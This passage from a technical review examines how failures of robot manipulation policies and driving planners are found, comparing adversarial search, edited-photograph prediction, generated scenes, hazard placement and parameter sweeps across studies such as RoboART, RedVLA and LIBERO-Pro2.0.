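Zhao and colleagues had a practical reason for requiring at least one success. They wanted to train the policy further on its own successful rollouts, and an environment without any provides nothing to imitate. A tester would need a different rule. If a policy fails with probability $p$ in a given environment, the chance of a mixed result in four rollouts is

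$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

This is 87.5% when $p$ is 0.5, but only about 19% when $p$ is 0.95. The rule therefore discards most environments where the policy nearly always fails, including some that a better policy could handle. For example, if an arm always drops its mug under a blue lamp, Q-DEG would give the blue lamp a score of zero, even though the failure is serious and perhaps easy to fix.

### Did the searches find different failures?

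CMA-ES found as many mixed environments as Q-DEG for the two weaker VLAs, but its environments looked more alike. For $\pi_{0.5}$, Q-DEG's mixed environments were both more numerous and more varied. Zhao and colleagues measured variety by using a pretrained image model to compare pictures of the environments. But two scenes can look very different and still cause the same failure, such as a gripper that always closes a few centimetres too far left.

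Their retraining results offer an indirect check. They trained $\pi_{0.5}$ further on successful rollouts from each search, then tested it in held-out environments. If two searches had found the same weaknesses, fixing the failures from one should also fix those from the other.

| Source of further training for $\pi_{0.5}$ | Success in CMA-ES's environments | Success in Q-DEG's environments |
|---|---|---|
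| None | 55.0% | 38.0% |
| Narrow random sampling | 49.4% | 61.8% |
| CMA-ES | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Q-DEG | 58.0% | 81.8% |

Training on Q-DEG's environments greatly improved the policy in those environments, but raised its success in CMA-ES's environments by only 3 percentage points. CMA-ES had apparently found a weakness that Q-DEG's more varied search had covered poorly. Many of the failures Q-DEG found seem to have been easy to repair, since even training on random variations helped a good deal. The pattern did not hold for OpenVLA-OFT, which improved in both sets of environments after training on Q-DEG's. A similar test would be a good way to find out whether a language model's suggestions expose new weaknesses or only new examples of old ones.

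### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, did without a simulator and edited photographs from the robot's own cameras instead. Their system, RoboART, predicts how well a policy would do under a new condition without running it there. It has four steps:

1. An image generator edits photographs of ordinary scenes according to a written instruction, such as adding a person close to the table.
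2. It makes four versions of each picture, and a vision-language model picks the one that best fits the instruction or rejects them all.
3. The policy's network processes the edited pictures. A program measures how far the network's internal activity is from its activity on ordinary training pictures, and flags a picture as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold.
4. The predicted success rate is the share of pictures that the program did not flag.

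The threshold comes from the policy's known success rate. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the program sets the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary pictures. If it then flags 90 out of 100 pictures with a raised table, the predicted success rate is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues tested two grasping policies under twelve conditions, with at least 20 real trials of each policy under each condition. The conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table background, four added objects, a person standing nearby, and a different table height. On average, the predictions were off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The predicted order of the conditions was also fairly accurate, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

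The most surprising result was that changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, even though the training data contained more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects and positions. A person standing nearby made almost no difference, and RoboART correctly predicted that table height would matter much more. Jin and colleagues also found that small changes in table height were important, although they studied training with a different policy.

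The researchers chose all twelve conditions themselves, so every failure occurred under a condition already on a human list, and the study doesn't test whether a language model can think of good ones. They also didn't compare their choice of conditions with random or adaptive selection. The language model in the system checks pictures, and the policy's own network makes the prediction.

RoboART could, however, make a language model's suggestions much faster to test. A model can write hundreds of possible conditions in a few minutes, but setting up each one in a laboratory takes time. RoboART could predict their effects first, so that researchers need to run real trials of only the worst. But Majumdar and colleagues note that their method can't detect the effects of changes that a camera can't see, such as a different mass.

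Some of the twelve failures may have had a common cause. When the researchers collected about 100 extra demonstrations for each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance, success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold under the other lights and backgrounds, where they had collected no new data. Red light and blue light may have exposed the same weakness, in which case counting failing conditions would overstate the number of different problems the policy had. However, the researchers did not try the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions, so other extra demonstrations might have had a similar effect.

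### Letting a language model write the whole scene

*SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a much larger part in testing. Given a task such as finding a fruit and putting it on the table, a language model writes several descriptions of rooms in which the task makes sense. Other model-based agents then build each room, starting with the walls, then adding furniture and finally small objects. One agent proposes changes, a second criticises them, and a third decides when to stop. Most objects are new, because an image generator draws each one and another model turns the picture into a 3D shape.

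After the robot attempts the task, another agent decides whether it succeeded. This agent can look up the positions of objects in the simulator and view pictures of them, so nobody has to write a separate success test for each task. Pfaff and colleagues checked 300 of its judgements by hand and agreed with all but one, in which a fruit had landed on the edge of a plate.

They tested the system with a hand-written pick-and-place policy and a deliberately worse version of it, using 100 generated scenes and four tasks. The standard policy succeeded in 16% of the scenes and the worse one in 12%. This difference is too small to support their conclusion that the scenes can distinguish a better policy from a worse one. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points. The comparison is more precise if both policies ran in the same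 scenes, but even in the most favourable case, only four scenes would have different outcomes for the two policies. If the policies were equally good, all four would favour the same policy about one time in eight.

The comparison tests two policies rather than two ways of making scenes, so it can't show whether a language model's rooms reveal more failures than random ones. Like Choi and colleagues' study, it lacks a baseline in which a program arranges the same objects by fixed rules. SceneSmith's rooms contain about 71 objects on average, compared with 11 to 23 for earlier generators. This clutter could plausibly cause failures that a sparse room would not, such as a gripper knocking over a glass on its way to an apple. But a program that adds more objects to a sparse room might cause the same failures. The 16% success rate also doesn't show whether the policy failed because of something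 particular to these rooms or because it is poor at the task in general.

### Harm during a successful task

A test can also find a new kind of failure by changing what counts as a failure. If a robot puts the mug on the shelf but knocks a knife off the counter on the way, the run would still count as a success in an ordinary success rate. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such events by adding one hazardous object to a scene while keeping the robot's task possible.

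Task-specific rules determine where the hazard goes. The policy first runs in the ordinary scene while a program records the gripper's path. The program then finds regions where the gripper travels, grasps or moves repeatedly back and forth, and places the hazard in one of them. If nothing unsafe happens, it moves the hazard towards the nearest point on the gripper's path, or towards the place where the gripper closed, and runs the policy again. An object at the edge of the table would probably have no effect, so this method is likely to take far fewer attempts than placing the hazard blindly.

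Within ten rounds of adjustment, the method produced the intended unsafe event in 64.9% of rollouts for the weakest of six VLAs and 95.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$. In most of the unsafe rollouts, the robot completed its task or had at least started to handle the right objects, so the policies were not simply breaking down in an unfamiliar scene. The weakest VLA had the lowest rate, probably because it often failed before it could cause the intended event.

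These failures differ in kind from a dropped mug because people decided to look for harm. The rules that placed the hazards used the robot's movements and did not need a language model. A language model might be more useful for suggesting which objects would be dangerous in a particular kitchen and which events should count as harm.

### Evidence from driving

Researchers have compared language-model-directed tests with rule-based ones for self-driving cars. This evidence comes from another domain, because a car has to avoid touching other objects, while a robot arm has to touch them in the right way. *PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a written request, such as a junction in Munich with a turning truck, into a traffic scenario. A language model extracts the city, road types, amount of traffic and vehicle mix from the request. Ordinary programs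 then fetch a real map and simulate the traffic, and the planner being tested has to steer one of the cars through it.

A comparison of PlannerForge with Scenario Factory 2.0, a rule-based generator, covered 200 requests from 50 cities. The planner collided 20.0% of the time in PlannerForge's scenarios and 6.1% of the time in Scenario Factory 2.0's. PlannerForge also produced 193 scenarios that ran without errors, compared with 144 from Scenario Factory 2.0.

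PlannerForge received the full request, while Scenario Factory received only the name of the city because it cannot use the rest. Heavier traffic or more trucks could cause more collisions whether or not a language model specified them. A better baseline would be a rule-based generator that draws the amount of traffic and the vehicle mix at random.

Both generators were given the same number of requests, but PlannerForge takes roughly ten times as long to write a scenario. In its own timings, writing a scenario took about 22 seconds and testing the planner took about 25. If the older generator needs 2 seconds per scenario, and the collision rates refer to scenarios that ran, PlannerForge would find about 15 collisions an hour and the older generator about 8. PlannerForge's advantage would then be about twofold rather than threefold.

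Some of these collisions may also be unrealistic, because the other vehicles follow fixed paths and may hit the tested car where a human driver would have braked. Gao and colleagues mention two related systems. ChatScene turns written prompts into dangerous scenarios for a driving simulator. LLM-attacker adjusts a hostile vehicle's path in a closed loop, so the simulation responds to what the tested car does.

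In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues changed 200 existing scenarios and compared their system, PlannerForge, with an earlier language-model tool, From-Words-to-Collisions. The earlier tool writes new vehicle coordinates directly, and only 31% of its changes were physically possible. PlannerForge's language model chooses a change, such as adding a car or making a driver more aggressive, and a traffic simulator calculates how the vehicles move. At least 94% of these changes were physically possible. By adding or removing vehicles, PlannerForge caused 58 new collisions, compared with 16 for the earlier tool.

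Most of that difference comes from physical validity, not from better ideas about what might be dangerous. The earlier tool's 16 collisions came from about 62 valid changes, a rate of 26%. With PlannerForge, about 32% of the valid changes that added or removed vehicles led to a new collision, compared with about 16% to 23% for its three other types of change. As with the shapes of mugs and plugs, the language model's choices were more useful when another program worked out the numbers. Neither tool was compared with random changes, and a car added at a random place would presumably cause some collisions too.

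## Do robot policies fail where a language model would look?

Semantic direction works best when policies fail on changes with a clear meaning, because a language model can suggest those changes. In tests of current policies, only some failures are of this kind. Some policies keep reaching for the usual object after the instruction names a different one, which a language model could easily think of. Others fail when a cup stands 4 cm further to the side. Three studies from October 2026 varied tasks systematically and recorded where policies failed, which helps to compare the two kinds of failure.

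### Sharp drops along a single number

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) set out to test *world models*, networks that predict what a robot's camera will see after each action and could therefore replace a simulator. To check the predictions, they first had to find where existing policies fail in an ordinary simulator.

The researchers started from scenes in which a policy succeeded, then moved, turned or resized one object in even steps and left everything else unchanged. In the RoboTwin simulator, they moved the object up to 40 cm either way in 4 cm steps, turned it up to 120 degrees either way in 20-degree steps, and scaled it from 0.4 to 2 times its normal size in steps of 0.2. The policy made ten attempts at each setting. Neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points became candidate pairs, and the researchers kept 60 of them.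 They did the same in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, with steps half as large. The table shows some of the drops they found.

| Object | First setting | Next setting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 20 cm from its base position | 24 cm | 100% to 0% |
| Tray | turned by −60 degrees | −80 degrees | 100% to 0% |
| Bottle | turned by −60 degrees | −80 degrees | 100% to 0% |
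| Roller | 0.6 of its normal size | 0.4 | 100% to 0% |
| Book (LIBERO) | turned by 40 degrees | 50 degrees | 100% to 70% |

With only ten attempts per setting, a policy that succeeds half the time at both settings would show a gap of 30 points or more by chance in about 26% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated every chosen pair with new random seeds. In RoboTwin, the same setting was worse in two fresh sets of attempts for 95% to 100% of pairs, depending on the type of change, and the two estimates of the drop differed by 2 points or less on average, so the drops are real, at least in the simulator. But the researchers selected the pairs for their large drops, so the results show that such boundaries exist but not how common they are.

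People use the same words for conditions on both sides of these boundaries. A cup 20 cm from its usual place and a cup 24 cm from it are both "further to the side". The boundary also depends on the policy, for example on the cup positions in its training data, so another policy might fail from 12 cm onwards or not at all. A language model can specify an exact distance such as 24 cm, but without results from the policy it has no basis for choosing 24 over 16 or 32.

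Random variation could find these failures too. If the policy fails at every distance from 24 to 40 cm on one side, about a fifth of uniform draws between −40 and 40 cm will land there. But random draws usually change many parameters at once, so a failed rollout does not show which one was responsible. A sweep changes one parameter at regular intervals, so it tests at least one point in any failing region wider than the interval. With only a few rollouts per setting, it may still miss a region where the policy fails only occasionally. If the success rate drops between 20 and 24 cm, the tester can try 22 cm and then either 21 or 23 cm, which locates the drop within a 1 cm interval using 20 more rollouts.

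Sweeping one parameter at a time takes few rollouts. In RoboTwin, one direction of movement has 21 settings, rotation has 13 and size has 9. At ten rollouts per setting, sweeping each separately takes 430 rollouts, while testing every combination of the three would take 24,570. A tester therefore has to decide which parameters to sweep, and which to sweep together.

Some sharp drops in success rate may be uninteresting because the task is impossible, for example if a cup at 24 cm is out of the arm's reach or a mug weighs 50 kg. A tester would need to check that the task can be done, perhaps by having planning software attempt it.

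World models reproduced these boundaries poorly. In 95.2% of 420 comparisons in RoboTwin, they underestimated the difference in success between the two settings. For the bottle, only two of seven models predicted any fall in success, and both predicted a fall of 20 points when the actual fall was 100. This could matter for semantic testing, because a world model might one day generate a wet counter or a tea towel without anyone having to build it in a simulator. These results suggest it would still be unreliable for predicting how far a mug can move before the policy fails.

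### An instruction that names another object

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept each scene the same and changed the instruction. Their ten simulated scenes came from LIBERO's Object suite, and each contained six objects. The usual instruction was to pick up one of these objects, and the altered instruction named another that was also visible and within reach. The researchers also built six similar scenes for a real robot.

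The tests covered two VLAs, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, and two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. The table shows their results after the instruction changed.

| Setting | Policy | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
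| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

All four policies succeed in at least 98% of attempts on this suite when given the usual instructions. An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because the scene and the instruction always point to the same object.

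The policies do process the instruction. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO's Object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% on its Goal suite. The Goal tasks use many of the same objects, so the scene reveals less about what to do. A simple classifier could also identify the newly named object almost perfectly from the internal activity of the two VLAs, yet this information seldom determined which object the arm moved towards. Jiang and colleagues found that further training on robot tasks had organised the internal activity more by scene and less by object, but they don't claim that this caused the failures.

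A different instruction, like the tea towel over the mug, is not among the numbers that randomization draws, so someone has to think of changing both the instruction and the object that counts as correct. A language model could probably suggest this without knowing anything about the policy. A short program can then go through all 50 wrong pairings of scene and object without further judgement.

A closely related suggestion, rewording the instruction without changing its meaning, would have found almost nothing. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark that changes LIBERO tasks in 42 ways, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 93.3% of attempts both with and without this change. A policy that chooses its target from the scene would also pass this test, so passing does not establish language understanding. A useful test needs tasks where following the instruction and following habit lead to different actions.

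The benchmark's developers saw similar behavior when they varied the task of putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket. Policies still made the usual grasping movement when the can was replaced or removed, and reached for its usual position when it was moved. These are individual observations, but they suggest that policies can depend on a scene's layout as well as on its objects.

### Which changes do the most damage?

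The main experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies under many kinds of change on the same eight tasks, two from each of LIBERO's four suites. It made 22 of the changes before the rollout and 20 during it. Six rounds of review, covering 19,776 rollouts, checked that the altered tasks were still possible, and faulty cases were corrected or removed. The experiment did not vary mass, friction or damping, so its results don't cover most of the physics that DrEureka randomized.

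The table gives success rates for three policies, averaged over the suites, for some of the changes made before the rollout.

| Change | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| New table texture | 61.3% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| Reworded instruction | 46.3% | 93.3% | 97.1% |
| New object colour or surface | 62.5% | 92.5% | 94.2% |
| Irrelevant clutter | 60.8% | 92.5% | 90.4% |
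| Error in the robot's calibration | 4.2% | 90.8% | 97.9% |
| Different starting position of the robot | 34.2% | 79.2% | 98.8% |
| Target object moved or turned | 2.9% | 73.3% | 60.4% |
| Two objects swapped | 0.0% | 65.0% | 6.1% |
| Different height of the destination or its support | 6.7% | 36.3% | 65.8% |
| Obstacle restricting the arm's path | 7.9% | 17.5% | 88.8% |
| Fixed change in timing, such as a delay | 5.0% | 0.8% | 86.7% |
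| Camera moved or turned | 58.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

A new texture, a new colour, clutter and a reworded instruction are the easiest changes to put into words, and each lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s score by less than 1 point. Its five worst results came from moving the camera, changing the timing, restricting the path, changing the height of the destination, and altering how the camera forms its image, for example with a different field of view. A simulator can usually represent four of these five changes as numbers.

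Camera and timing changes also hurt most of the other policies. Of the 17, 13 succeeded in at most 20% of attempts when the camera was moved or turned, and 15 succeeded in at most 5% when the timing was altered. These results fit what Peng and colleagues found for delay and what Jin and colleagues found for camera position, although both of those findings concern training.

The size of each change varies from task to task, so the ranking partly reflects how large the developers made the changes. Moving a camera by 1 cm might do less harm than replacing the whole tabletop. The comparison between policies is more reliable, because they all faced the same changes.

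Physical Intelligence's two VLAs, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, had nearly opposite weaknesses. The camera change lowered $\pi_0$'s score by only 5 points but reduced $\pi_{0.5}$'s to zero, while the calibration error made $\pi_0$ fail nearly every time and left $\pi_{0.5}$ almost unaffected. A language model given only the task and the scene would have to make the same suggestions for both policies, so its best suggestion for one would be a poor one for the other. To do better, it would need information about the policy's training or results from earlier rollouts.

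Training a policy on one set of changes may not make it robust to another. One version of OpenVLA-OFT was further trained on data from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier benchmark of LIBERO scenes altered before the rollout. It averaged 59.2% success over the 22 changes made before the rollout in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, compared with 58.9% and 59.3% for two versions not trained on that data. It succeeded in just under 10% of attempts when the camera was moved or turned.

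The developers also combined changes. Five policies had success rates of 70% to 88% when an object's fit in a container was altered and 87% to 99% when its colour was changed, but only 9% to 13% when both were changed. It would be surprising if a colour change that did little harm alone became so damaging to five different policies. The combined rates are also all close to one task in eight, and the other two combinations that included the altered fit gave almost the same result. The combined scenes may have made most of the tasks impossible, or differed from the single changes in some other way. If the effect is real, testing fit and colour separately would miss it.

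### What changed and why the policy failed

Knowing which change preceded a failure does not explain the failure. For example, an obstacle in the arm's path may block the movement, or the sight of it may confuse a policy that could otherwise have got past. These two problems need different fixes and different follow-up tests.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes an experiment that helps separate them. It places an obstacle on the route while the arm is carrying an object, always leaving another route open. In some rollouts, the policy received pictures of the obstacle immediately. In others, for about an eighth of the length of a normal task, it kept receiving the last picture from before the obstacle appeared.

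| Policy | Success with current pictures | Success with the old picture |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 16.8% | 13.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 21.1% | 41.3% |
| Anchor-Align | 13.9% | 25.6% |
| FastWAM | 18.3% | 36.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 9.0% | 50.0% |

Four of the five policies did better when they could not see the obstacle at first. For those four, at least some of the failures seem to come from how the policy reacts to the changed picture rather than from the obstacle blocking the arm. The result is not conclusive, because the obstacle stayed for different lengths of time in different cases, and some obstacles may have been gone by the time the arm arrived.

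The developers trained $\pi_{0.5}$ further on 800 demonstrations with changed conditions and 800 ordinary ones, then tested it on other tasks. Its success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with obstacles in the path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with camera changes. The obstacle failures may have come from a lack of practice. Camera changes alter the relation between a position in the image and the movement that reaches it, which is probably harder to relearn from a few demonstrations.

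Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) offer weaker evidence in *GreenWAM* that perception matters. Their model can predict video of a robot at work and also control the robot. Continuing to train it on video prediction while adapting it for control raised success in randomized scenes by 8.0%. The prediction training may have helped the policy interpret scenes that looked different, but it could also have helped in other ways.

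Watching a failed rollout can narrow down the cause without settling it. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of world models, two experts labelled each failure as a planning failure, such as choosing the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as dropping the right one. They agreed in 92% of cases, but the labels describe visible behaviour, not what went wrong inside the policy. If a robot closes its gripper beside a mug, that is an execution failure whether it misjudged the mug's position or received a command too late.

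The distinction matters for a language model's suggestions. Suppose a red bowl next to the mug makes a policy fail by forcing the gripper to approach from a different angle. The obvious follow-up, trying other bowls and colours, would produce more failures without revealing the cause. Testing a range of approach angles would be more informative.

### Three ways to reach a failure

None of these studies tested what a language model would have suggested. The grouping in the table is therefore inferred from their results and from the information a language model could be expected to have without access to the policy's rollouts.

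| Failure | Most likely way to find it |
|---|---|
| Policy picks up the usual object after the instruction names another | semantic suggestion |
| Policy makes the usual grasp after the object has gone | semantic suggestion |
| Policy fails when two objects swap places | semantic suggestion |
| Cup fails at 24 cm, bottle at −80 degrees, roller at 0.4 of its size | numerical sweep |
| Policy fails with a displaced camera or a delay | numerical sweep |
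| Policy fails with certain obstacles in the arm's path | semantic choice, then numerical search |
| Policy fails with certain replacements for the target object | semantic choice, then numerical search |
| Policy fails if an object moves at a certain moment | semantic choice, then numerical search |

The failures in the first group occur when the meaning of the scene or instruction changes, and the exact size of the change matters little. A suggestion such as "ask for a different object" is therefore specific enough to find the failure, and a handful of rollouts can confirm it. The engineer does not need to know beforehand that the policy relies on habit.

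Most engineers would already vary the parameters in the second group, such as the positions of the camera and the cup. A language model could suggest that somebody might knock the camera, but this adds little if engineers are going to sweep the camera's position anyway. The difficult part is finding the value at which the policy starts to fail, which is only possible by running rollouts.

In the third group, the simulator may have no ready-made parameter for the change, and a description of the change isn't enough to predict the outcome. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, for example, when the target was replaced with another object of the same kind, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 95% of attempts on the Goal suite and 0% on the Object suite. With a restricted path, it succeeded in 3% to 7% of attempts on three suites and 53% on the fourth. The tasks differ between suites, which must account for some of this,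 but "replace the object" and "restrict the path" are evidently too vague to predict a failure. Someone has to turn each idea into quantities, such as the width of the gap and its distance from the mug, and then search over them. *Geometric Red-Teaming* divided this work between a language model, which chose which part of an object to change, and an optimiser, which chose how far to change it.

Timing belongs in the third group because the same change can have different effects before and during a rollout. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the destination had moved beforehand and in 29.2% when it moved after the robot had grasped the object. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with success in 6.3% of attempts when the camera had a fixed offset and 60.8% when it moved during the task. A language model could suggest that a person slides the plate away while the robot is carrying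 food to it. Finding how late the plate can move without the robot missing it would then require testing a range of times for the move.

The groups depend on what the engineer has already built. Once a simulator includes a movable obstacle with an adjustable gap, the gap is an ordinary parameter, and engineers can run later policies through the same sweep without a new suggestion. A language model's idea may be most valuable the first time. Engineers still have to repeat the numerical search for every policy, because $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ failed under such different conditions.
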